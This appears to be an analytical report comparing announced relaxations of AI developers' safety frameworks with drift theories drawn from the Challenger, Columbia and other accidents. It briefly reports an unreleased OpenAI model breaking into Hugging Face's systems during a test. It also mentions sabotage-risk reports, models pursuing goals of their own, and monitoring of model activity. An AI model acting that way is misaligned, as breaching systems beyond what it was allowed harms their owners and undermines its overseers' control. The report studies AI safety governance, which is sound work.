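# Whether publicly announced relaxations of AI safety commitments fit a model of unnoticed drift

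## Safety frameworks and the relaxations developers have announced

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release, and what they will do if they reach that point. These policies are generally called *safety frameworks*. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. Several have since loosened their original commitments, mostly openly, in a blog post or a list of changes.

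Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety scientist, and Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, both described how organisations slide away from their own safety rules, moving slowly toward danger without the people involved recognising it. Many of the AI companies' revisions also loosen safety rules step by step, but the companies announced them. A theory about what insiders fail to notice may not cover changes that insiders wrote up and published. Judging this requires knowing what the companies promised and what they changed.

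### How a framework works

Safety frameworks are built from conditional promises. If a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model whose grasp of biology could help someone make dangerous weapons. Such a model needs stricter protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, and in May 2025 it began applying the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to the models it judged to need them.

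OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, a model crosses the "High" threshold if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests for signs that a new model has crossed a threshold. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them, ask for deeper study or recommend safeguards. Company leadership makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

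A High model needs strong security during development and adequate safeguards before release. The level above High is "Critical", for capabilities that make an unprecedented kind of threat possible. Critical models need safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what would be good enough at that level.

A framework's *stated limit* is the level at which its text requires action. Deciding whether a model has reached that limit takes judgement. OpenAI treats test scores as one input to a broader assessment, and Anthropic has reported that some of its models came close to a threshold and that it could not tell whether they had passed it.

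In this report, a *commitment* is any statement in a framework that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". This definition comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of how frameworks change between versions. A *relaxation* is a change that weakens, narrows or removes a commitment. A developer can relax a commitment by replacing "will" with "may", raising the threshold, covering fewer models, dropping an outside party, publishing less, or softening what happens when a model fails a test.

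Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026. Developers that make a material change to their framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to provide a changelog with each update.

### How developers report a revision

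A *revision account* is the developer's own published statement of what it changed. Zhu gathered every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be retrieved, up to July 2026, together with the accounts. Seven developers had revised at least once, nineteen times in all, and they reported the revisions in four ways:

- A redline, meaning a copy of the new text with every change from the old text marked. Anthropic has published five, and nobody else has published any.
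- An itemised changelog, which lists individual changes, often in an appendix. Six revisions came with one.
- A narrative account, usually an announcement post that explains the revision in prose. Four revisions had this.
- Nothing. This covers four revisions, all by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

A redline shows every edit, but not which edits are important or whether they strengthen or weaken the framework. The other forms cover only the changes the company thought worth mentioning, and by Zhu's stricter count they leave 64% of material changes unidentified.

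Zhu's tallies warrant some caution because Claude models did much of the first coding and all of the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. The old and new wording that Zhu prints side by side is firmer evidence, since anyone can check it against the documents.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than any other developer. The table draws on the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) and, for version 3.4, on Zhu's corpus.

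| Version | Date | Main announced changes | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three | Changelog |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Changelog |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower scope for ASL-3 security | Redline |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Complete rewrite | Narrative post |
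| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Redline |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | More outside review of risk reporting | Redline |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Redline |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research | Redline |

Some of the smaller revisions are relaxations, and Anthropic described them plainly. With version 2.0, it disclosed that its latest evaluations had run three days past the three-month interval, and it lengthened the interval, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In version 2.2, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security has to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under state control, but now it excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as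 well as state-compromised insiders.

Other changes strengthened the commitments. In version 2.1 of its safety framework, Anthropic added a threshold and committed to re-examine all its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, the power to request external review of the company's risk reporting and to approve the choice of reviewers.

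Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, more than in any other revision in the study. Fifty-six weakened a commitment, removed one or moved one to another document; four strengthened one; and 26 were additions.

The best-known change concerns the *pause commitment*, a promise to stop or delay training or release when the required safeguards are not ready. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became capable enough to need ASL-3 security and that security was not in place, Anthropic would stop training until it was. Version 3.0 replaces this with a narrower rule. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development and release as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it has left the decision open. Version 3.0 also drops a promise to delete a model's weights if the company could not secure them.

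Anthropic's earlier commitment was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote in the earlier policy that contained a *competitor clause*, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones. On their reading, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and reserved the right to lower it if others did not match it, whereas it now starts from a lower level and raises it if others raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

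The old policy also required Anthropic to meet the next security standard above ASL-3 once its models reached the relevant threshold. That standard was roughly RAND Security Level 4, a benchmark for protecting model weights from state-level attackers. Version 3.0 includes it only among "industry-wide recommendations", measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt but does not commit to adopting alone. Anthropic's reason is that a single developer cannot bear such costs while competitors race ahead.

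A less noticed change concerns AI that does AI research. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 replaces that threshold and a second one with a single higher threshold, and it turns the obligation to write the case into a recommendation for the industry. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that its newest model did not cross the entry-level threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult", and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

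Anthropic's revision lowered none of the protections already in place, and the company now commits to ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological risks whatever its competitors do. It added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If a report relies on comparing Anthropic's contribution to risk with everyone else's, the board and the trust must approve it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and alignment. The company grades itself on these goals but says they are not hard commitments. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards prove more effective, if the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.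 They still expect the loss of the pause commitment to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely.

Anthropic announced the loosening publicly, but in fairly abstract terms. In its announcement post, it wrote of "more realistic unilateral commitments" and of separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but did not use the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was blunter. In a separate blog post, which Williams and Freund quote, he called the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the new policy. Version 3.0 is also the only version since May 2025 for which Anthropic published no redline.

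### OpenAI

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, marked "Beta", on 18 December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. At least three of the twelve items in the second version's changelog contain relaxations.

Item 4 removes persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the framework. OpenAI now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Item 4 also moves nuclear and radiological capabilities, along with part of the old model autonomy category, from the tracked risks to a new class called Research Categories. OpenAI studies the dangers in this class but hasn't set thresholds that trigger safeguards. Under item 10, "Deprioritize safety drills", OpenAI wanted to replace the drills with continuous adversarial testing.

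Item 11 adds a competitor clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The changelog describes this new permission with the verb "clarify". To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer.

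The remaining changes mostly add detail or tighten requirements. OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own tracked category, with matching safeguards. It committed to tests that approximate what a determined attacker could get out of its models. It also made two documents a standard part of its decisions, one on a model's capabilities and one on the safeguards, and dropped a method of checking safeguards that it considered flawed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the revision, describes it as a sharper focus with "stronger requirements". The post's opening covers the additions, but a reader would need the changelog to learn about persuasion or the competitor clause.

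In August 2026, OpenAI was still only planning the next change to its framework. It had written in version 2 that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, and that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. The framework required this slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

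On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite. Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened its practices. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, stronger isolation of research systems from the internet, and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

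OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, rates the model Critical, the first to receive that rating, and judges its safeguards sufficient for release. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. According to the post, safeguards at this level must cover both misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the three tracked categories and the High and Critical levels from version 2 of the framework, so the company changed its practice well before any rewrite of the text.

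### Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework dates from 22 September 2025. In version 2.0, from February of that year, one threshold for AI that accelerates AI research referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 instead compares progress with "historical rates". The earlier threshold could be measured roughly, but without a multiple or a base period, it is hard to see what evidence would show that a model had crossed it.

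Version 3.0 also allows DeepMind to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Zhu found no such provision in 2.0. DeepMind announced the revision in a post, where it presented the changes as strengthening the framework and said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but a reader of the post would not learn that the research threshold had become vaguer. Of the changes in 3.0, Zhu coded seventeen as weakenings, seven as strengthenings and eight as additions.

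By contrast, version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, includes a six-item list of changes in the document itself. It strengthens ten commitments, weakens six, and adds eleven. Weakenings were in the minority in only two other revisions that Zhu traced.

### Meta, Microsoft and Naver

One of those two is Meta's. The company published its framework in February 2025 and replaced it on 7 April 2026 with a second version, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The first version classed a model as "high" risk if it would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophe, and the rule for such models was "Do not release". The new rule is "Deploy with mitigations", which lets Meta release a high-risk model outside the company once it has built and validated measures that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and has strong additional evidence that those measures withstand deliberate attack. The changelog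 shows both phrases in a single line.

No other developer has announced a relaxation as plainly as this, but how much it relaxes the rule is less clear. The old rule already required Meta to work on bringing a high-risk model down to moderate risk, which suggests that a route to release existed, and the new one sets a demanding standard of proof. Zhu therefore marked the change as moving in both directions, and counted it as a weakening because the study's rules count all mixed cases that way. The same revision added 57 new commitments, far more than any other.

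Microsoft and Naver made smaller changes. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which its changelog lists as "adjusting the update cadence" to fit regulation. Naver, a Korean company, had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It dropped the sixfold trigger in the second version of its framework, in July 2026, and said in a press release that separate criteria for context, use case and impact had replaced it.

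### xAI

xAI issued two drafts of its framework in February 2025 and then new versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. It published no account of any of these revisions. Between the drafts and the August version it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Until June 2026 it had a numerical condition for releasing a model: on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they have reason to believe are false, the rate of dishonest answers had to stay below one in two. The June version has a general standard of acceptable risk where the number used to be.

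xAI strengthened some commitments as well, ten of them in the August version and ten more in June. Anyone could download two versions and compare them, so nothing here was secret in the strict sense. But these are not announced relaxations, and they offer a useful comparison with the rest.

### Three readings

Zhu traced twelve revisions line by line and found that about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. This pattern resembles the drift that Rasmussen and Vaughan described, but the companies explained most of these revisions, so they had presumably noticed the changes.

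Publicly announced relaxations may still fit the model of unnoticed drift, because people can announce every step and lose track of how far they have gone. They may instead be a different kind of failure, in which companies know what they are giving up and do so under pressure from competitors. A third, more hopeful possibility is that a company that has to write down each change and defend it in public may still be aware of the limit.

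## What goes unnoticed in Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts

Whether announced relaxations fit a model of unnoticed drift depends on what the people in that model fail to notice. Rasmussen and Vaughan differ on this, but in both accounts people knew a good deal about what they were doing, and in Vaughan's they signed documents about it.

### Rasmussen's model

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, objected to the usual approach of explaining accidents by finding the person who broke a rule. He argued that practically nobody follows work rules to the letter. Civil servants can strike by "working to rule", and even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons of time and workload. After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, but this explains little, because people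 had followed the same practice for years without an accident.

Rasmussen wanted to describe the pressures on everyone in the organisation instead. Imagine all the ways a group of people could do their work as a space, and the way they do it today as a point in that space. The space has three boundaries:

- Economic failure. Past this line, the work costs more than the organisation can afford.
- Unacceptable workload. Past this line, the work demands more effort than people can or will give.
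- Unacceptable performance. Past this line, people lose control of the hazard. This is the *danger boundary*, the real point past which serious harm becomes likely.

Managers push the work away from economic failure by asking for efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures move the work toward the danger boundary. People also constantly vary how they work to suit local conditions. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Alone they would have no overall direction, but through them people discover which changes save money or effort, so the work moves steadily in one direction. This can happen without anyone deciding to be less safe. Rasmussen called it "migration", and later writers mostly call it *drift*.

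Safety campaigns push the other way while someone keeps them up. In Rasmussen's diagram, they produce a perceived boundary inside the real one, which leaves a margin for error. People rely on the boundary they perceive, so if they have misjudged it, they can believe they still have a margin when none is left.

Operators rarely find out where the boundary of safe operation is, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence. If someone breaches one layer, the others still hold, so an operator who skips a check gets the same result as one who performs it. How far one person can safely go also depends on what others have done. If two people each check the same valve, either can skip the check without harm, but they can't both skip it. Neither can tell from their own work alone whether skipping it is safe.

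Rasmussen expected the defences to decay under steady cost pressure until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour could set off an accident. If an extra precaution had blocked that trigger, another would probably have set off an accident later.

Rasmussen's model consists of a diagram and an argument, with no measurements to support it. He drew on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, but didn't compare them with organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe. His cases make the mechanism plausible, but they can't show how often such pressure leads to an accident.

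### The Zeebrugge ferry

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Rasmussen drew a tree of the decisions that led to the accident. The ship had become less stable because a shipyard added equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Other decisions affected how the crew docked and departed. Managers transferred the ship to the Zeebrugge route, where the berth had its own design, and the crew worked under time pressure and the company's standing orders.

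These people worked in different departments and organisations and made their decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time locally. The managers who moved the ship to a new route certainly knew that they had moved it. But none of the people in the tree could see, as an investigator can afterwards, how their own decision would combine with the rest.

Rasmussen found that decisions can be hard to pick out in routine work. Experienced staff choose between familiar options without analysing them, and in his field studies he struggled to isolate separate decisions at all. But a new version of a company's safety framework has a date and an approval process, so the people who write it can hardly miss that they are making a decision.

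Rasmussen also distinguished whether managers have the right priorities, for example whether they will pay to maintain the defences, from whether they know what their business decisions mean for safety. The pressures in his model act on both careless and unaware managers. A company that knowingly trades some safety for money can therefore be drifting in his sense if it doesn't know how close it is to the boundary. His preferred remedy was to make the boundaries visible to the people working near them, which assumes that this ignorance causes much of the damage.

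### When the accepted margin moves

Rasmussen later applied the model to hospitals with Richard Cook, a physician. The title of their paper, *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), comes from nuclear slang for a boiler that has filled completely with liquid water and become hard to control. They thought a hospital with every bed occupied behaved similarly.

In one case, a surgical team could not move its patient to the recovery room because the room was full. One patient there was waiting for a bed in intensive care. The patient occupying that bed was waiting for a place on an ordinary ward, and a patient on that ward was waiting for a relative to drive him home. In a hospital with spare beds, a late lift home would hardly matter, but here it held up an operating theatre.

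Their paper also adds a "marginal boundary" to the original diagram, which marks the limit of what an organisation currently treats as acceptable. It lies inside the danger boundary, whose exact position nobody knows because only accidents give clear information about it. People who deliberately cross the marginal boundary know they are violating their colleagues' norms. If they cross it by accident, they call it a near miss and quickly move back inside it.

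People have reasons to test the margin, because doing so can save money and effort. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin". Someone goes past the accepted limit on purpose, no accident follows, and the organisation gradually accepts the new position. The margin usually moves back in after a painful, well-publicised accident, then gradually moves out again during a long quiet period.

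In one of their examples, surgical teams had got used to starting an anaesthetic before the patient had an intensive care bed, assuming one would become free. One day the patient due to leave the bed got worse, and the team had to call off an operation on a patient who was already under anaesthetic. The staff had known all along that they were starting without a bed, but by then it was routine.

In this version of the model, people can be fully aware of a step when they take it and later stop thinking of it as a step. This makes the model easier to apply to deliberate changes than the 1997 version, but it has less evidence to support it. Cook and Rasmussen themselves pointed out that there was little research on what moves the margin.

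### Why Vaughan gave up on misconduct

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers and NASA's went ahead.

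The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger disaster blamed a flawed decision and the years of tolerated damage that preceded it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Only the second possibility, that they should have known but did not, is compatible with unnoticed drift.

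Vaughan first assumed that NASA's managers had knowingly broken rules. She had already published a theory of organisational misconduct, in which competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, their structure gives them the opportunity, and regulators fail to stop them. She wanted to add a case of an organisation that wasn't run for profit, and NASA seemed ideal. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers".

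*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes why Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis of misconduct at NASA. Her definition of misconduct required broken rules, so she closely studied the three most controversial violations in the commission's report. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the actions had complied with NASA's rules. She then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using sources that included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators.

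Some of the most damning evidence looked different in context. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the damaged boosters, and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. A NASA document from before the first flight explained that engineers knew some risk would remain whatever they did, and that the procedure required them to decide before each launch whether they could accept it.

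Vaughan made a similar argument about the word "catastrophe", which Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly used in a memo six months before the disaster. At NASA the word was an official category for the consequences of a part failing, and it applied to over 700 parts. She concluded that NASA's managers and engineers would not have read the memo as a strong warning.

Vaughan showed that NASA had followed its procedures far more closely than the Presidential Commission believed, but her case that the warnings sounded ordinary to everyone who received them is weaker. In the memo, parts of which the commission reprinted, Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and the launch facilities with it, which is hard to read as bureaucratic routine.

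### How damage became acceptable

Vaughan's explanation was the *normalization of deviance*, the process by which people repeatedly redefine signals of danger as acceptable until insiders see them as normal. At NASA this happened in five steps. Engineers found a signal of danger, such as a burnt O-ring on a recovered booster. NASA officially acknowledged the problem, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

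The first acceptance set a numerical standard for how much damage was tolerable. When the next mission came home safely, the standard became a precedent. The Presidential Commission documented how far this went:

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 1981 | 0.053 inches eroded from a primary O-ring | No report to the top-level review before the next flight |
| Feb 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted: predicted maximum was 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 gone |
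| Jan 1985 | Hot gas past a primary ring, and heat damage to a backup ring for the first time | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| Apr 1985 | A primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup lost 0.032 | A formal launch constraint, which the project manager then waived |

The original design allowed for no O-ring erosion. By April 1985, one ring had eroded by nearly twice the maximum that engineers had calculated, and their calculation had assumed that the ring would seal. When a member of the commission suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, that the limits had risen along with the damage, Mulloy agreed.

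The Presidential Commission and Vaughan saw the same pattern but disagreed about what people were thinking. Vaughan found that engineers and managers had accepted the risk together, using charts made by the same engineers who later opposed the launch. They worked under tight budgets and a crowded schedule, and took compromises between cost and safety for granted. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because if one failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas O-ring erosion had no serious economic consequences.

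A safety check made the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints by forcing air into them, and NASA raised the pressure so that the test would expose a bad seal. The higher pressure also made holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas. In the nozzle joints, problems rose from 12% of flights to 56% after the first increase in pressure, and to 88% after the second. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer told the commission that they had known about this side effect. They had accepted it because they wanted proof that the joints sealed.

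### The waivers

After inspecting the boosters from the April 1985 flight, Mulloy and a problem assessment committee at Marshall placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. This sounded to the commission like an order to stop flying until someone fixed the joint. Mulloy waived it before each remaining flight, six in a row before *Challenger*, which infuriated several members of the commission.

According to Vaughan, the word "waiver" had been misunderstood. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review but did not in itself stop a launch. A waiver was a document granting an exception to a rule once engineers had completed that review. Officials signed and recorded waivers, which were not secret. Vaughan built her theory on an organisation that relaxed its requirements through such paperwork.

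But the paperwork did not reach everyone who needed it. NASA's rules required project staff to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme manager, one level above Mulloy's office. The Presidential Commission found that neither the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, nor Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at headquarters, knew of the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness. Someone had therefore broken a reporting rule, which counts against Vaughan's claim that NASA broke no rules.

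Officials can record every relaxation and still leave their superiors with a false picture, as a clerical error before *Challenger*'s launch also shows. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Asked why, the engineer who had requested the closure told the Presidential Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal. The staff who ran the system marked the problem closed anyway, five days before the launch, and the launch constraint never came up in the final review.

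### What everyone knew

"Everyone knew about the recurring O-ring damage," Vaughan writes. She thought the real question was how they understood the risk. In August 1985, staff from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every previous case of erosion and said it was safe to continue flying.

"Everyone" is an exaggeration. The Presidential Commission quoted John Young, the chief of the Astronaut Office, who called the O-ring "the secret seal" and said nobody he knew had heard about it. NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known the backup ring might not work. People throughout the booster project knew about the damage, and word of it had reached headquarters, but knowledge was patchier elsewhere, and fewer people knew how weak the backup was.

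Vaughan gives two explanations for why people who did know carried on. The first concerns the signals of danger, which were mixed because engineers would make a repair and then see several flights without damage. Some were also weak, because the damage seemed to come from freak conditions that would not recur. Once damage was common, the signals became routine, and people took them as evidence that the joint was behaving as expected.

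The second explanation is *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's division of work keeps overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even though no one is concealing it. Before each launch, NASA held reviews at four levels. At the lowest level, engineers argued for days over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts and debate had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data were gone.

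After the damage in January 1985, for example, Thiokol presented its most detailed analysis so far at Marshall and, for the first time, linked the leakage to cold weather. Two weeks later, according to the Presidential Commission, the top-level review included a single reference to the damage and no mention of temperature. A year after that, Thiokol's engineers tried to stop the launch because of cold weather.

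NASA's safety officials were no better placed to notice. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the internal safety offices depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was more independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard about problems only if NASA's engineers considered them serious. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

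Still, some people had noticed the danger. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, opened an October 1985 report with the word "HELP!" and later told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Presidential Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

Boisjoly told Vaughan that her book made the engineers "sound like puppets". He had a point, because he had predicted a disaster in writing and argued against the launch, which doesn't fit a story in which insiders were blind to the danger. Her theory can allow for people like him if it is about the judgement the organisation acted on rather than what each employee believed.

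It is also hard to establish what the managers believed, because they testified after seven people had died, when they had every reason to say they had thought it was safe. Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, but the others had reason to accept an account that cleared them of deliberate wrongdoing. The charts and memos from before the disaster are better evidence. In them, engineers repeatedly gave technical reasons to accept the damage, which would be strange to do for years if they all privately expected a catastrophe.

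### *Columbia*

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, to a known problem it had accepted for years. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return to Earth sixteen days later. Vaughan (2006) recounts in *NASA Revisited* that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly called it an acceptable risk. "We were comfortable with it," the programme manager said shortly after the accident.

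Engineers asked for satellite images of the wing while *Columbia* was still in orbit. Managers turned them down, having decided that the foam strike was a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair to make after landing. As with the O-rings, people throughout the agency knew about the foam, but the agency had officially classified it as nothing to worry about.

The staff had largely changed since 1986, so the second accident supports Vaughan's view that the causes lay in the organisation and not in particular managers. But it is not an independent test of her theory, because both accidents happened at NASA, and Vaughan joined the *Columbia* investigation and wrote a chapter of its report.

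### Dekker's stronger claim

In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker extended these ideas to aviation. He describes drift into failure as a slow movement toward the edge of safety, driven by scarcity and competition, and writes that the people involved often "do not even see it."

His main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000. The plane was an MD-80. A large screw and nut moved its horizontal tail up and down, and the thread had worn away until it gave out. Mechanics were supposed to grease it regularly. In the mid-1960s, the manufacturer recommended doing so every 300 to 350 flight hours, but the interval grew:

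| Year | Hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

Over the same period, the airline extended the interval between checks for wear from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. According to Dekker, nobody broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines wrote the maintenance guidance together. Each extension was modest compared with the previous interval and saved money immediately, while the reduction in safety went unseen as long as the planes kept landing safely. The extensions also changed what counted as a problem. Before 1985, missing a 2,500-hour wear check would have been an incident worth reporting, but by 1996 the official schedule no longer included that check.

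This case looks more like the revision of a safety framework than Zeebrugge does, since the written standard itself drifted. But did the people involved fail to notice? Dekker says it is often unclear to insiders that their decisions have loosened a constraint. He adds a weaker claim, that when they do see it, they may not foresee the consequences.

His evidence fits the weaker claim better. An engineer who raises an interval from 1,000 hours to 1,200 knows that it is longer. The 1996 change is the most likely to have gone unnoticed, because it replaced a limit in flight hours with one of eight months. Only someone who knew how much the airline flew its planes could see that the interval had grown by more than half. Mechanics also didn't have to record their wear measurements, so nobody could follow the trend. People therefore probably lost track of how much had changed in total, but the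 evidence doesn't show that they were unaware of the individual steps.

### Five things that can go unnoticed

"Unnoticed" covers at least five different things in these accounts:

- The decision: people don't realise that they are choosing to do something differently.
- The breach of a rule: they don't realise that what they are doing is against the rules.
- The total distance moved: they notice each step but lose track of how far they are from where they started.
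- The danger: they know what they have changed but misjudge how risky it has become.
- The interaction with others' decisions: they understand their own change but can't see what it does in combination with everyone else's.

A theory requires something to go unnoticed if it would no longer explain the case once people had noticed it. Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts differ considerably in what they require to go unnoticed.

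| Must this go unnoticed? | Rasmussen | Cook and Rasmussen | Vaughan | Dekker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | No | No | No | No |
| The breach of a rule | No | No | No | No |
| The total distance moved | No | Largely | Only what it means | Largely |
| The danger | How close it is | How close it is | Yes | Yes |
| The interaction | Yes | No, but it adds to the risk | In part | In part |

None of these accounts requires people to be unaware of their own decisions. Whether people break rules also matters little. Rasmussen treats rule-breaking as an ordinary part of work, and Cook and Rasmussen describe people crossing the accepted limit on purpose. But Vaughan and Dekker both concluded that the people in their cases had followed the rules.

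The total distance from the starting point matters most to Dekker and to Cook and Rasmussen, who describe people judging each step against the last one. That would have been much harder if the airline had compared every new interval with the original 300 hours. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy asked in January 1985 for a summary of all previous O-ring erosion, and headquarters received one in August. The people who read these summaries saw the whole history and still concluded that it was safe to fly, so in Vaughan's theory people can know the total distance as long as they misjudge what it means.

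Vaughan's account has the strictest requirement, which is that people don't understand how great the danger is. If NASA's managers had understood how likely a disaster was and launched anyway to keep to the schedule, her original theory of misconduct would have been right after all. Rasmussen's account requires less, because companies can know that they are taking risks to save money as long as they don't know exactly where the boundary of safe operation is.

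Rasmussen treats the interaction between people's decisions as essential, because one person's safe limit depends on what the others do. Vaughan is more concerned with information that gets lost on its way up to the people in charge, who could have known every decision the engineers made and still have missed the doubts behind them.

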